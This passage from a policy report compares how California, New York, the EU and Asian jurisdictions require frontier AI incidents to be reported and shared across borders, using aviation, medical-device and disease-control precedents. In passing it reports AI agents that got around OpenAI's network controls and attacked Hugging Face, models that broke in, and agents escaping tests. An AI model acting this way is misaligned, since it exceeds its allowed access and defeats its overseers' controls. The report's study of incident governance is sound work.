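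Under these definitions, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. No one is known to have been injured, and the damage was presumably far below a billion dollars, so only the deception category could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's network controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived the company and whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public-records law.

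A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. The theft of a model's weights, for example, does not count until someone is hurt, even if the thieves are about to use the weights in an attack.

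The report can be very short. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the developer fills in a state form with the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved its internal use of a model. The developer does not have to give a cause or describe a remedy.

New York's RAISE Act largely copies these definitions. In the New York State Senate's text, the first kind of incident is again unauthorised access to a model's weights, which counts only if someone dies or is injured. Reports must contain the same information as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main difference is the deadline, which is 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), or 24 hours if danger is imminent. Reports will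 go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

Developers will probably follow New York's three-day deadline in California too, since the same companies operate in both states. A report filed after three days will contain less about causes than one filed after 15, but SB 53 requires so little information that a developer could send both states the same one-page report.

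Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. That month, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who reads a company's internal records could find incidents the company had missed. Anthropic's staff found such incidents in August 2026 while gathering material for an outside review.

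### China, South Korea and Japan

China has an older reporting duty, in Article 14 of its 2023 rules on generative AI. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop it, correct the model (for example by retraining it) and report to the authorities. It must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. Separate rules on synthetic media require companies to keep records and report promptly. The Future of Life Institute points out that these duties are not directly tied to catastrophic or frontier-safety events. They are broader than the American laws in that they apply even when nobody is hurt, but a theft of weights or an agent's escape from a test may produce no illegal content, and so may not trigger the duty to report it.

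South Korea's general AI law imposes binding obligations on developers above a computing threshold, but neither the law nor its enforcement decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues found the country's only reporting provision in the 2026 AI guidelines for the financial sector, which ask financial companies to report immediately to their supervisor if an AI incident that could escalate into a systemic risk has occurred or may occur. The guidelines therefore cover near misses, and companies don't have to judge whether an incident is material before reporting it. However, the guidelines are voluntary and apply to the financial company that uses a model, not to the model's developer. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a further rule for developers of high-performance AI, which may fill part of this gap.

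Japan's two provisions are in a guideline on how the government buys and uses generative AI. One applies to public bodies and the other to their suppliers. A developer that sells nothing to the Japanese government has no duty under either.

| Rule | Trigger | First report due | Recipient | Penalty | Near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
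| EU: Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | None of its own | Only if the developer finds them material |
| EU: AI Act, Article 73 (in effect from December 2027) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | Administrative fines | No |
| California: SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority if urgent | Up to $1 million | Only some deception by a model |
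| New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Only some deception by a model |
| China: generative AI rules | Illegal content or use | No fixed period | Relevant authorities | Under other laws | Not as such |
| South Korea: financial guidelines (voluntary) | AI incident that could become systemic | Immediately | Financial supervisor | None | Yes |
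| Japan: procurement guideline | Incident with generative AI in government | No fixed period | Another public body | None stated | No |

### May the recipient pass the report abroad?

Under the EU's AI Act, incident reports can be shared with regulators outside the EU if a confidentiality arrangement is already in place. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, and Article 55 extends that protection to incident reports. But Article 78(5) allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in non-EU countries if they have concluded arrangements with them that guarantee an adequate level of protection. The Act names no such arrangements and sets no deadline for concluding them, and there would be little time to negotiate one after an incident.

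Article 78(4) might allow a faster warning. It provides that the confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". The AI Office could rely on this to warn a foreign regulator that a particular model has a dangerous fault, without disclosing trade secrets. However, the paragraph only preserves rights that exist elsewhere in the law, and it does not mention countries outside the EU.

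Evidence that the AI Office gathers itself may be harder to share than the report that prompted the inquiry. The Omnibus gave the office wide powers over AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The office can order a company to keep data, demand explanations, and inspect business premises in the Union. But under the official text from the Council of the EU (2026), information collected under these powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". A Canadian inquiry into an injury in Canada probably falls outside that purpose. The Act doesn't settle the question, though, and a lawyer could argue that Article 78(5) would mean little if foreign regulators could never use what they received.

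If an EU member state's authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information. The AI Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. No authority outside the EU has a similar right.

California's law is more restrictive. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". When doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. A cautious official would read this list of recipients as complete, although the law does not expressly forbid sending a report to a foreign regulator. A foreign regulator could not get the reports through a public-records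 request, because they are exempt. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will also produce a yearly report containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

A report is therefore most likely to get from California to another country through the federal government, which may receive the reports. SB 53 places no conditions on what it does with them. Another possible route is the 24-hour rule, which requires the developer to notify an appropriate authority but does not say that the authority must be American. If the danger is in Vancouver, the Canadian police would seem to have jurisdiction.

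New York's wording is the most permissive of the three. The office may pass reports to "other governmental entities at its discretion", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It is unclear whether these include foreign governments. The office sits within the Department of Financial Services, which is an advantage for sharing reports abroad because the department supervises branches of foreign banks and is used to dealing with their home regulators.

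China's rules on generative AI require officials to keep confidential any trade secrets they learn through oversight, and do not mention foreign authorities. In 2025 the Chinese foreign ministry published an action plan that supports sharing information about threats worldwide. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* says it is uncertain how China will put this into practice. Reports under the Korean guidelines go through the existing financial channel, so whether they can be shared abroad probably depends on the supervisor's agreements with its foreign counterparts. Japanese reports go from one part of the state to another, and nothing suggests they were designed for use abroad.

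The EU drafted the form for Article 73 reports with the OECD's common framework in mind, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. A foreign regulator that received one of these reports might therefore find its format familiar.

All these restrictions apply to the authorities. The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not stop a developer from sending its own report to every country where it has users, and a regulator that wants to share a report can ask the developer for consent. This is the quickest solution today, but it depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

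### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries, like Canada and Brazil, have many users of frontier AI but no company that develops it. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU as a whole, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria and Brazil. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, and accepted only primary texts. They used the same eight-step procedure to decide whether each document dealt with general-purpose AI, and asked an outside expert to check the results for each jurisdiction. If a completed search found no rule on a subject, the team recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish that country from those nobody had examined.

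For serious incidents, the paper records 78 absences and 27 operative provisions. It argues that a working duty to report needs a recipient, a triggering event, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. Only three of the 27 provisions state both a time limit and a consequence. Two are in the EU AI Act, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts. Nineteen state no consequence. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no duty to report, and France and Germany have only the EU's. Outside the EU, none of the 20 jurisdictions has a binding duty in force that applies to model developers.

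A provision may omit penalties for good reason. Two of the Indian provisions deliberately separate reporting from punishment to encourage companies to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* supports this reasoning, since systems for learning and systems for accountability tend to need opposite designs, and few systems in other industries achieve both aims. But India made that choice openly, while most of the 19 provisions with no stated consequence look unfinished, and many also lack a clear trigger or deadline.

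Eight of the 27 provisions route AI incidents through a channel built for something else, such as data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime. This saves time because the regulator already has powers over the companies and everybody knows the procedure. But unless the reporting criteria are changed, they cover only the events the channel was built for. If an AI system gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice without leaking personal data, interrupting a service or moving money suspiciously, the company may not have to report it through any of these channels. Some agencies have adapted their criteria to include AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that involve deepfakes or generative AI, and India's cybersecurity agency lists AI-assisted attacks among the events that firms must report within six hours.

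The study is a working paper, and some of its counts need care. It includes recommendations alongside legal duties, so 27 overstates how much anyone must report. It counts Article 73 as binding and in force, although the postponement leaves that article with no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027. It also finds no binding duty to report near misses, but its method excluded duties triggered by near misses from this category, so it could have missed a standalone one. Because the study left out laws that do not deal with general-purpose AI, its "confirmed absences" mean only that a country has no rule written for these models. Other laws may still apply. For example, a Canadian company whose chatbot leaks personal data may have to report the leak under privacy law.

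### What developers have promised

Developers could close some of these gaps voluntarily, but by November 2025 they had promised very little. The Future of Life Institute looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Two of the five had made narrower commitments to governments. Anthropic had said it would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second level of safeguards at the time. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

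Both commitments cover a model's capabilities, and neither would require a report after an accident. Anthropic's mentions only the American government. Google DeepMind's could include foreign authorities, but the company decides which ones are appropriate. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had agreed on contacts at government agencies for particular kinds of risk and had a procedure for reaching them within 24 hours. This arrangement is more specific than anything the institute found at the American companies, though the account rests on Z.ai's own survey answer.

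The companies have promised to share more with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. One company could warn another in a different country within hours, without a confidentiality arrangement between their governments. But the institute found it unclear how the agreement works in detail, and regulators have no right to see the information shared under it.

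Anthropic's disclosure of its break-ins and OpenAI's offer of a direct contact for the Canadian police went further than these promises, but both followed particular events.

### Stolen weights and users in four jurisdictions

Suppose on Monday 11 January 2027 a developer in San Francisco discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model. The developer knows of no injuries. It has users in California, New York, Germany and South Korea. The thief can now run the model without the company's safeguards, so the governments of all four places have good reason to want a warning.

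California and New York do not require a developer to report the theft of model weights unless it results in death or injury, because only then is the theft a critical safety incident under their laws. The 24-hour reporting rules depend on the same definition, so they do not require a report either.

In Germany, the answer depends on whether the developer has signed the Code of Practice. If it has, it must send a first report to the AI Office by Saturday 16 January, because the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly covers the exfiltration of weights. If it has not, it can argue that Article 55 requires no report yet, since the theft has not led to any of the four results in the Act's definition. The AI Office might answer that the theft of the weights is serious harm to property, though that is a strained reading when the company still has its own copy. The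 AI Office would do better to rely on another part of Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the model. If the office hears of the theft, it has good reason to ask whether the developer met this requirement, and it can fine a company that ignores a formal request for information.

The South Korean guidelines place no duty on the developer. They ask a bank to report an AI incident that may occur, so a bank that used the model and heard about the theft might tell its supervisor at once. But the theft wouldn't affect the bank's own service, so the bank would probably learn about it from the news.

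If the thief also took users' conversations, European data protection law would require a report to a privacy regulator within 72 hours. That report would concern the personal data, even though the theft of the weights was more dangerous.

Now suppose that in March a criminal group uses the stolen model to attack a hospital in Germany, and a patient dies.

| Where users live | 11 January: theft discovered, no known injury | March: a death linked to the stolen model |
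|---|---|---|
| California | No report due | 15 days; 24 hours if more deaths are imminent |
| New York | No report due | 72 hours; 24 hours if more deaths are imminent |
| Germany | Code signatory: AI Office within 5 days. Non-signatory: probably no report due | Code signatory: AI Office within 10 days. Non-signatory: without undue delay |
| South Korea | No duty on the developer; guidelines ask banks to report a possible systemic incident | The same |

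The American definitions don't depend on where the death happens, so a death in Germany would probably trigger reports to the California and New York authorities. But the deadlines start only when the developer knows its model was connected to the death, which may never happen. The group runs the model on its own computers, so the developer has no logs of the attack. The German police would have to work out which model the group used, and the developer could then find out from the police or the press.

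If they do make the connection, the AI Office and California will each have a report. The AI Office can share the confidential contents of its report with the South Korean regulator only if the Commission has a confidentiality arrangement with that regulator. California's law doesn't list any foreign recipients. If the same group attacks a hospital in Busan next, none of these laws would have required anyone to warn South Korea.

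The simplest improvement would be for California and New York to make any theft of a frontier model's weights reportable, whether or not someone has been hurt. This should not lead to the flood of trivial reports that the Frontier Model Forum worries about. Completed thefts should be rare, and they are not trivial, because the developer cannot undo one once someone else has a copy.

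## How do aviation, medicine and disease control handle incidents that cross borders?

When an airliner crashes abroad, governments have already agreed by treaty on most of the rules for who investigates, who may take part and what they must share. They have not yet agreed on such rules for AI incidents. Medical-device regulators exchange warnings without a treaty. Disease control has a treaty with a 24-hour reporting deadline, but countries have sometimes ignored it.

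### How an air accident investigation works

The rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, to which almost every country belongs. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the rules but does not normally investigate accidents itself, as its *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. Countries investigate them, and each country's rights depend on its connection to the aircraft.

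Suppose an airliner designed in France and assembled in Canada is registered in Ireland, leased to a Turkish airline, and crashes in Kenya. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2020), Kenya, as the State of Occurrence, must notify the other four countries "with a minimum of delay", even if some details are missing. It must also investigate, but may delegate all or part of the work to another country or a regional body. If it neither investigates nor delegates, the others can ask to take over. If Kenya does not reply within 30 days, the country that asked should investigate with the information it has, but gains no right to the wreckage by doing so.

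Kenya would also have to investigate some near misses, which for an airliner means events with a high probability of an accident. The aviation term for these is "serious incidents", which has a different meaning in the EU AI Act. An older edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2010) says the difference between a serious incident and an accident "lies only in the result".

France, Canada, Ireland and Turkey may each appoint an accredited representative, normally an investigator from their own accident agency. These representatives can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, attend the reading of the flight recorders and join discussions about causes. The French and Canadian representatives can bring advisers proposed by the companies that designed and assembled the aircraft, so the companies' engineers take part but answer to a government investigator. Representatives and advisers must hand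 over all the relevant information they have and may not reveal findings without Kenya's consent. However, representatives may report to their own governments so that those governments can act on a danger.

Countries whose citizens died have fewer rights. Each may send an expert to visit the scene, see the facts that Kenya has approved for release and receive the final report. Any other country must give Kenya the relevant information it has if Kenya asks, and no rule for cars or AI imposes a comparable duty.

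The investigator in charge controls the flight recorders and must have them read without delay, in another country's laboratory if necessary. If a court also wants them, a court official can carry them to the laboratory, so the court keeps custody while the investigators get the data.

Kenya should produce a preliminary report within 30 days. It then sends a draft of the final report to the countries that took part. The edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) that took effect that November cut their time to comment from 60 days to 30, though they can have it extended to 60, according to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation. The final report should be public within 12 months if possible. If it is late, Kenya must publish a statement on each anniversary of the crash. Investigators can recommend safety measures at any stage. A country that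 receives a recommendation does not have to follow it, but has 90 days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing.

The investigation must be separate from any proceedings about blame. Kenya may not release cockpit voice recordings, witness statements or the draft report for other purposes unless an authority it has designated decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. ICAO's reason for this restriction is that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if their words are released.

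These rules work partly because the countries need one another. Kenya may never have investigated that type of aircraft and needs help from its designers in France, while France needs access to the wreckage in Kenya. Smaller agencies can also get help from their neighbours. Crispin Orr, chief inspector of Britain's air accident agency, writes that 38 European states have signed a voluntary code under which any of them can request support at the start of a major investigation.

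### What cooperation achieved after the 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. In both cases, one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Before the first crash, most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

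Indonesia led the first investigation, and the NTSB took part because the aircraft was designed and built in the United States. The investigators quickly recognised the danger from the sensor. Nine days after the crash, the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to respond. Indonesia published a preliminary report within a month of the crash.

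The 737 MAX kept flying, however. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA expected the new instructions to keep the aircraft safe until Boeing had changed the software. Three months later, the Ethiopian crash killed 157 people. Indonesia and the United States had shared the crucial information, so the failure was in how the FAA used it. Annex 13 could not have corrected that, because investigators can recommend a grounding but not order one.

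Ethiopia led the second investigation. It had no laboratory that could read the recorders, so it sent them to the BEA, the French air accident agency, and published a preliminary report in under four weeks. In September 2019, while both investigations were still open, the American investigators made seven safety recommendations to their own country's regulator. The recommendations concerned the assumptions that designers make about how pilots respond to several alerts at once (NTSB, 2019). Perhaps the best result of the cooperation was that two crashes abroad led an American agency to criticise how the United States judged the designs of its most important aircraft maker.

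The investigation did not prevent punishment either. American prosecutors separately charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA, and in January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle the case.

### Why countries grounded the aircraft on different days

Each country's aviation regulator decides whether an aircraft may fly there. China grounded the model the day after the Ethiopian crash, noting that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The EU followed on 12 March. That day the FAA said its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. Canada reversed its position on 13 March after its experts saw satellite data suggesting that the two flights had moved similarly. The United States followed a few hours later, citing the refined satellite data and new evidence from the wreckage.

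| Authority | Grounded the 737 MAX | Return to service |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | First commercial flight in January 2023 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

These countries acted before the French laboratory had read the recorders, so they disagreed mainly about how much evidence a regulator needs before it grounds an aircraft. Waiting for data is usually sensible, because two crashes of a new type can be a coincidence. The FAA had less justification for waiting than any other regulator, because it had itself estimated about 15 future crashes. China made the better decision with less information. A single world regulator that followed the FAA would have grounded the aircraft two days later than China did.

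The authorities kept cooperating despite the disagreement. Nine foreign authorities, including China's, joined an FAA-convened review of how the United States had approved the flight controls. European regulators, who had relied more readily on the FAA's approval before the crashes, also examined the redesigned aircraft themselves.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, almost three years after Annex 13's 12-month target had passed. The report blamed the accident on MCAS. The American investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause, but thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's training and use of emergency procedures.

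Under the 2020 edition of Annex 13, Ethiopia had to include the substance of the American comments in its final report or, if the Americans wished, attach the comments. According to NTSB (2022), Ethiopia did neither, and the agency took "the unusual step" of publishing them on its own website. NTSB (2023) added more criticism a month later because the final report contained new material that Ethiopia had not shown the Americans. In particular, Ethiopia traced the faulty sensor readings to electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production, whereas the NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. The agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it was "unprecedented" not to have had a chance to comment (The Jakarta Post, *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report*, 2023).

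France had a right to take part because its laboratory had read the recorders. Its accident investigation agency, the BEA, also complained that Ethiopia had said too little about the crew's performance, especially early in the flight, before MCAS switched on. *US NTSB Criticizes Ethiopian MAX report* (Thomas, 2023) lists ten serious omissions or criticisms in the American comments alone.

Ethiopia and the United States each had something to protect, since the Ethiopian government owns the airline and Boeing is one of America's largest exporters. France had less reason to defend Boeing, because Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, has its headquarters in Toulouse, although a French company and an American partner make the 737 MAX's engines. The BEA's view therefore lends some weight to the American complaint about the crew, but it does not settle the dispute about the sensor.

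Annex 13 did not force Ethiopia to follow the procedure, and ICAO cannot fine a country that ignores it. But the American and French investigators had seen the evidence, so they could publish an informed disagreement that anyone can read alongside the report. When the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's driver assistance, the test file was secret, so outside researchers could not publish an informed disagreement.

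### How medical-device regulators warn one another

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group that includes regulators from the United States, the EU, Japan and China. It runs a programme in which regulators exchange confidential reports on serious problems with devices sold in more than one country. A regulator uses a standard form to tell the other participants about the device, the problem and what it has done so far. Regulators must agree to protect confidential information before they can join the programme.

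Suppose regulators in Australia learn that six patients received too much insulin from the same model of pump. They do not yet know whether the software is at fault, and the manufacturer has not recalled the pump. They can still send a report, because the exchange covers worrying trends as well as recalls. If Canada has two similar cases and Brazil has three, the regulators can see a pattern that none of them would have recognised alone.

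A public alert at that stage might frighten patients away from a pump that is working properly, which is a good reason to keep these reports confidential. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from seeing how often regulators send them or whether anyone acts on them. In 2018, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that devices withdrawn in one country often stayed on sale in others. Some of these differences may have been justified, since countries have different rules and sometimes different versions of a device, but the exchange does not lead every country to take the same action.

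Regulators in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) share sensitive information without a treaty. They have information to share mainly because national laws require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries. Few countries require this of AI developers, so regulators in an identical exchange for frontier AI would probably have little to share at first.

### The 24-hour rule for disease outbreaks

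The International Health Regulations, a treaty overseen by the World Health Organization (WHO), require countries to notify the WHO of events that might become an international emergency. Four diseases must always be notified, even after a single case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For other events, the country answers four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
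- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Officials can often answer the questions before they know the cause, which is an advantage over a definition based on the number of deaths. However, the 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the first patient, so a government that is slow to assess an outbreak can also be slow to report it.

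The outbreak of Covid-19 in Wuhan showed how the system can fail. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a notice on the website of the city's health authority, rather than from a notification by the Chinese government. On 1 January the WHO asked China to verify the information. The regulations require at least an initial reply within 24 hours, but China supplied information only on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus days before a group of scientists published its genome on 11 January. Nobody can be sure how much a faster reply would have changed, but other countries could not develop a test specific to the virus until they had the genome.

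The WHO could not impose penalties, but it could act before China replied because the International Health Regulations let it use information from unofficial sources and then ask the government to confirm it. This safeguard is useful because it does not depend on the country with the most reason to withhold information.

A country may also suffer for reporting quickly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. That experience could discourage other governments from promptly reporting a dangerous variant. AI developers may likewise worry that disclosing an incident will lead to an investigation.

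### Lessons from nine reporting systems

Whether people report incidents depends a great deal on who receives the report, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Its nine case studies are American: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, because they can punish companies that do not report. Agencies without that power, which people may trust more, tend to run the systems meant for learning. The FAA, for example, handed its confidential aviation reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity and some protection from penalties.

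A regulator may also not want to receive accident reports about a product it approved, because they can make it look careless. The Dutch vehicle authority has this conflict of interest when it receives reports on the Tesla system it approved, even if it handles them properly.

Collecting reports from several sources catches more incidents than relying on one. By one estimate, 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. For the same reason, an AI reporting channel that only developers can use would miss many incidents.

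The study covers industries chosen for their robust reporting systems, so it is better evidence of what good systems have in common than of how often they fail. Its examples also reveal little about what happens when a report has to be sent to another country.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis's argument for bringing two principles from aviation into the EU AI Act. He argues that reports should be separate from liability, so that a company does not supply the evidence against itself by reporting, and that independent authorities should investigate. At present, Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate its own incident. The European Commission's draft guidance gives that article several purposes, including early warning and accountability, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The study of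 nine industries found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability.

Protecting the company this way need not harm someone hurt by its AI system if there is evidence besides the report. In aviation, the safety investigation protects only certain records, and prosecutors and victims bring their own cases, as they did against Boeing. Of the two principles, the independent investigator seems more valuable, because a company can misunderstand what went wrong even when its report can't be used against it. Anthropic, for example, had to revise its first explanation of its models' break-ins.

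### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Each of these arrangements depends on conditions that frontier AI meets only in part.

| Condition | Aviation | Medical devices | Disease control | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that covers incidents | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Physical evidence in the affected country | Wreckage and recorders | Usually the device | Patients and samples | Rarely; the developer has most of the logs |
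| Few manufacturers | Yes, for large airliners | No, thousands | Not applicable | Few developers, but many people can run open models |
| Agreed test of severity | Yes, in detail | Common reporting criteria | Four questions and a list | Differs from law to law |
| Protection for what people report | Strong but not absolute | Regulators keep it confidential | None against travel bans | Little protection from liability |

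A treaty is probably the least urgent of these. Medical-device regulators share warnings without one, and China did not reply on time even though the health regulations required it to. Aviation's treaty matters mostly because it gives countries the right to take part in investigations and see the evidence, a right they could also grant one another through a narrower agreement.

The lack of physical evidence is a much greater problem. After a plane crash, the wreckage is in the country that has to investigate, and the manufacturer's country needs access to it. After an AI incident, most of the evidence is usually in the developer's country. If the two countries stop cooperating, the developer's country can continue investigating, but the affected country can do very little. The attack on Hugging Face was an exception because the victim had its own log. Airliners also carry recorders that meet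 an international standard, but no such standard specifies what AI developers must record or how long they must keep it.

A plane crash happens in one place, so one State of Occurrence can lead the investigation. Grok produced sexual images of people in many countries within the same few days, and each of those countries had an equal claim to lead. Annex 13 has no rule for such a case. The nearest equivalent would be to let the developer's country lead, since it has the evidence, but that country may also have the strongest reason to protect the company.

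Cooperation from a handful of frontier developers would cover most of the strongest models, much as cooperation from Boeing and Airbus covers most large airliners. This advantage disappears for models that anyone can download. Ansari points out that there is no shared way to monitor a model that runs on a customer's own computer. An investigator might then have no log of the incident and no company that knew about it.

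Aviation's definitions are precise enough for officials in different countries to classify an incident the same way. Under the 2010 edition of Annex 13, serious injuries include those that require more than 48 hours in hospital and broken bones other than simple fractures of the fingers, toes or nose. Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, found no uniform way to judge when an AI incident is serious. Countries could agree on one fairly easily for physical injuries, but it would be much harder for incidents such as an AI agent escaping from a test and hurting nobody. The four questions about disease outbreaks may be a better model for those cases, because they concern what could happen next.

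Without investigators, outsiders have to learn from whatever becomes public. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases rely mainly on media reports, whereas aviation databases contain the results of specialist investigations. A journalist can establish that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but usually cannot find out why.

### The problem of dangerous capabilities

Aviation investigators can publish almost everything they learn about a fault. The reports on the 737 MAX explain in detail how one bad sensor could bring down an airliner. Publishing this helped engineers correct the design and did not make it easier for anyone to crash another plane.

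An equally detailed report on a frontier model could be dangerous. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, a full account would include the requests that got past its safeguards and perhaps the model's answers. Another person could try the same requests on a competitor's model. Even without those details, others would learn from the model's success that the attempt was worthwhile. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes between safety hazards, where sharing information is critical to learning, and security vulnerabilities, where sharing it carries risks. Some frontier incidents involve both. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through previously unknown software flaws, so the explanation that other developers needed was also useful to criminals until someone fixed the flaws.

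The closest match in aviation is the handling of suspected sabotage. An investigator who suspects it must immediately inform the security authorities, who share less of what they learn. Cybersecurity researchers commonly tell the software's maker about a flaw first and publish the details after it is fixed. That would work for many flaws in the safeguards around a model, but not for a dangerous ability in a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because the developer can't change their copies.

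Governments also have reasons to keep evidence secret. China's aviation authority could join an American review of Boeing's flight controls because neither country expected the other to gain a military advantage from it. The United States would be unlikely to let Chinese officials read transcripts of a frontier model's most effective cyberattacks, and China would be unlikely to share such transcripts with American officials. The most useful part of Annex 13 is giving accredited representatives full access to the evidence, but governments would find this part the hardest to accept in such cases.

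This reason for secrecy is weaker for other AI incidents. An explanation of why a chatbot recommended ten times the proper dose contains nothing a terrorist could use. Even after a dangerous incident, investigators could tell other countries which model was involved and which safeguard failed, and leave out the method. That would often be enough for a foreign regulator to ask the developer whether people in the regulator's country were at risk.

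## How could countries coordinate their response to a frontier AI incident?

Most AI incidents need no international response. If a chatbot defames a mayor in Norway, Norwegian courts can deal with it. But if thieves copy the weights of a frontier model, every country is exposed and may have only days to prepare. Somebody has to tell these cases apart quickly, usually before the facts are clear, and know whom to contact in other countries.

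### When does an incident become international?

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for deciding what international action, if any, an incident calls for. They began with 27 features of an incident that might matter and kept those that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent in another field, and were simple enough for an official to assess early on. The official works through eight criteria in order and reaches one of three results: escalation, which triggers an international response; an alert, which warns other countries or offers them help; or a "discard", which means no international action.

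| Criterion | What the official decides | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help to cause the event? | Continue; a confident no ends the assessment, but a doubtful one keeps it open |
| 2. Scope | Do the rules cover this kind of system? (The framework excludes none, even military ones) | Continue |
| 3. Immediate danger | Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, with no confirmed containment? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop the system? | Escalate |
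| 4. Pattern | Does a recent incident have the same root cause? | Add the harms together and continue |
| 5. Severity | Has any one kind of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that requires action abroad? | Escalate; in some milder cases, alert |
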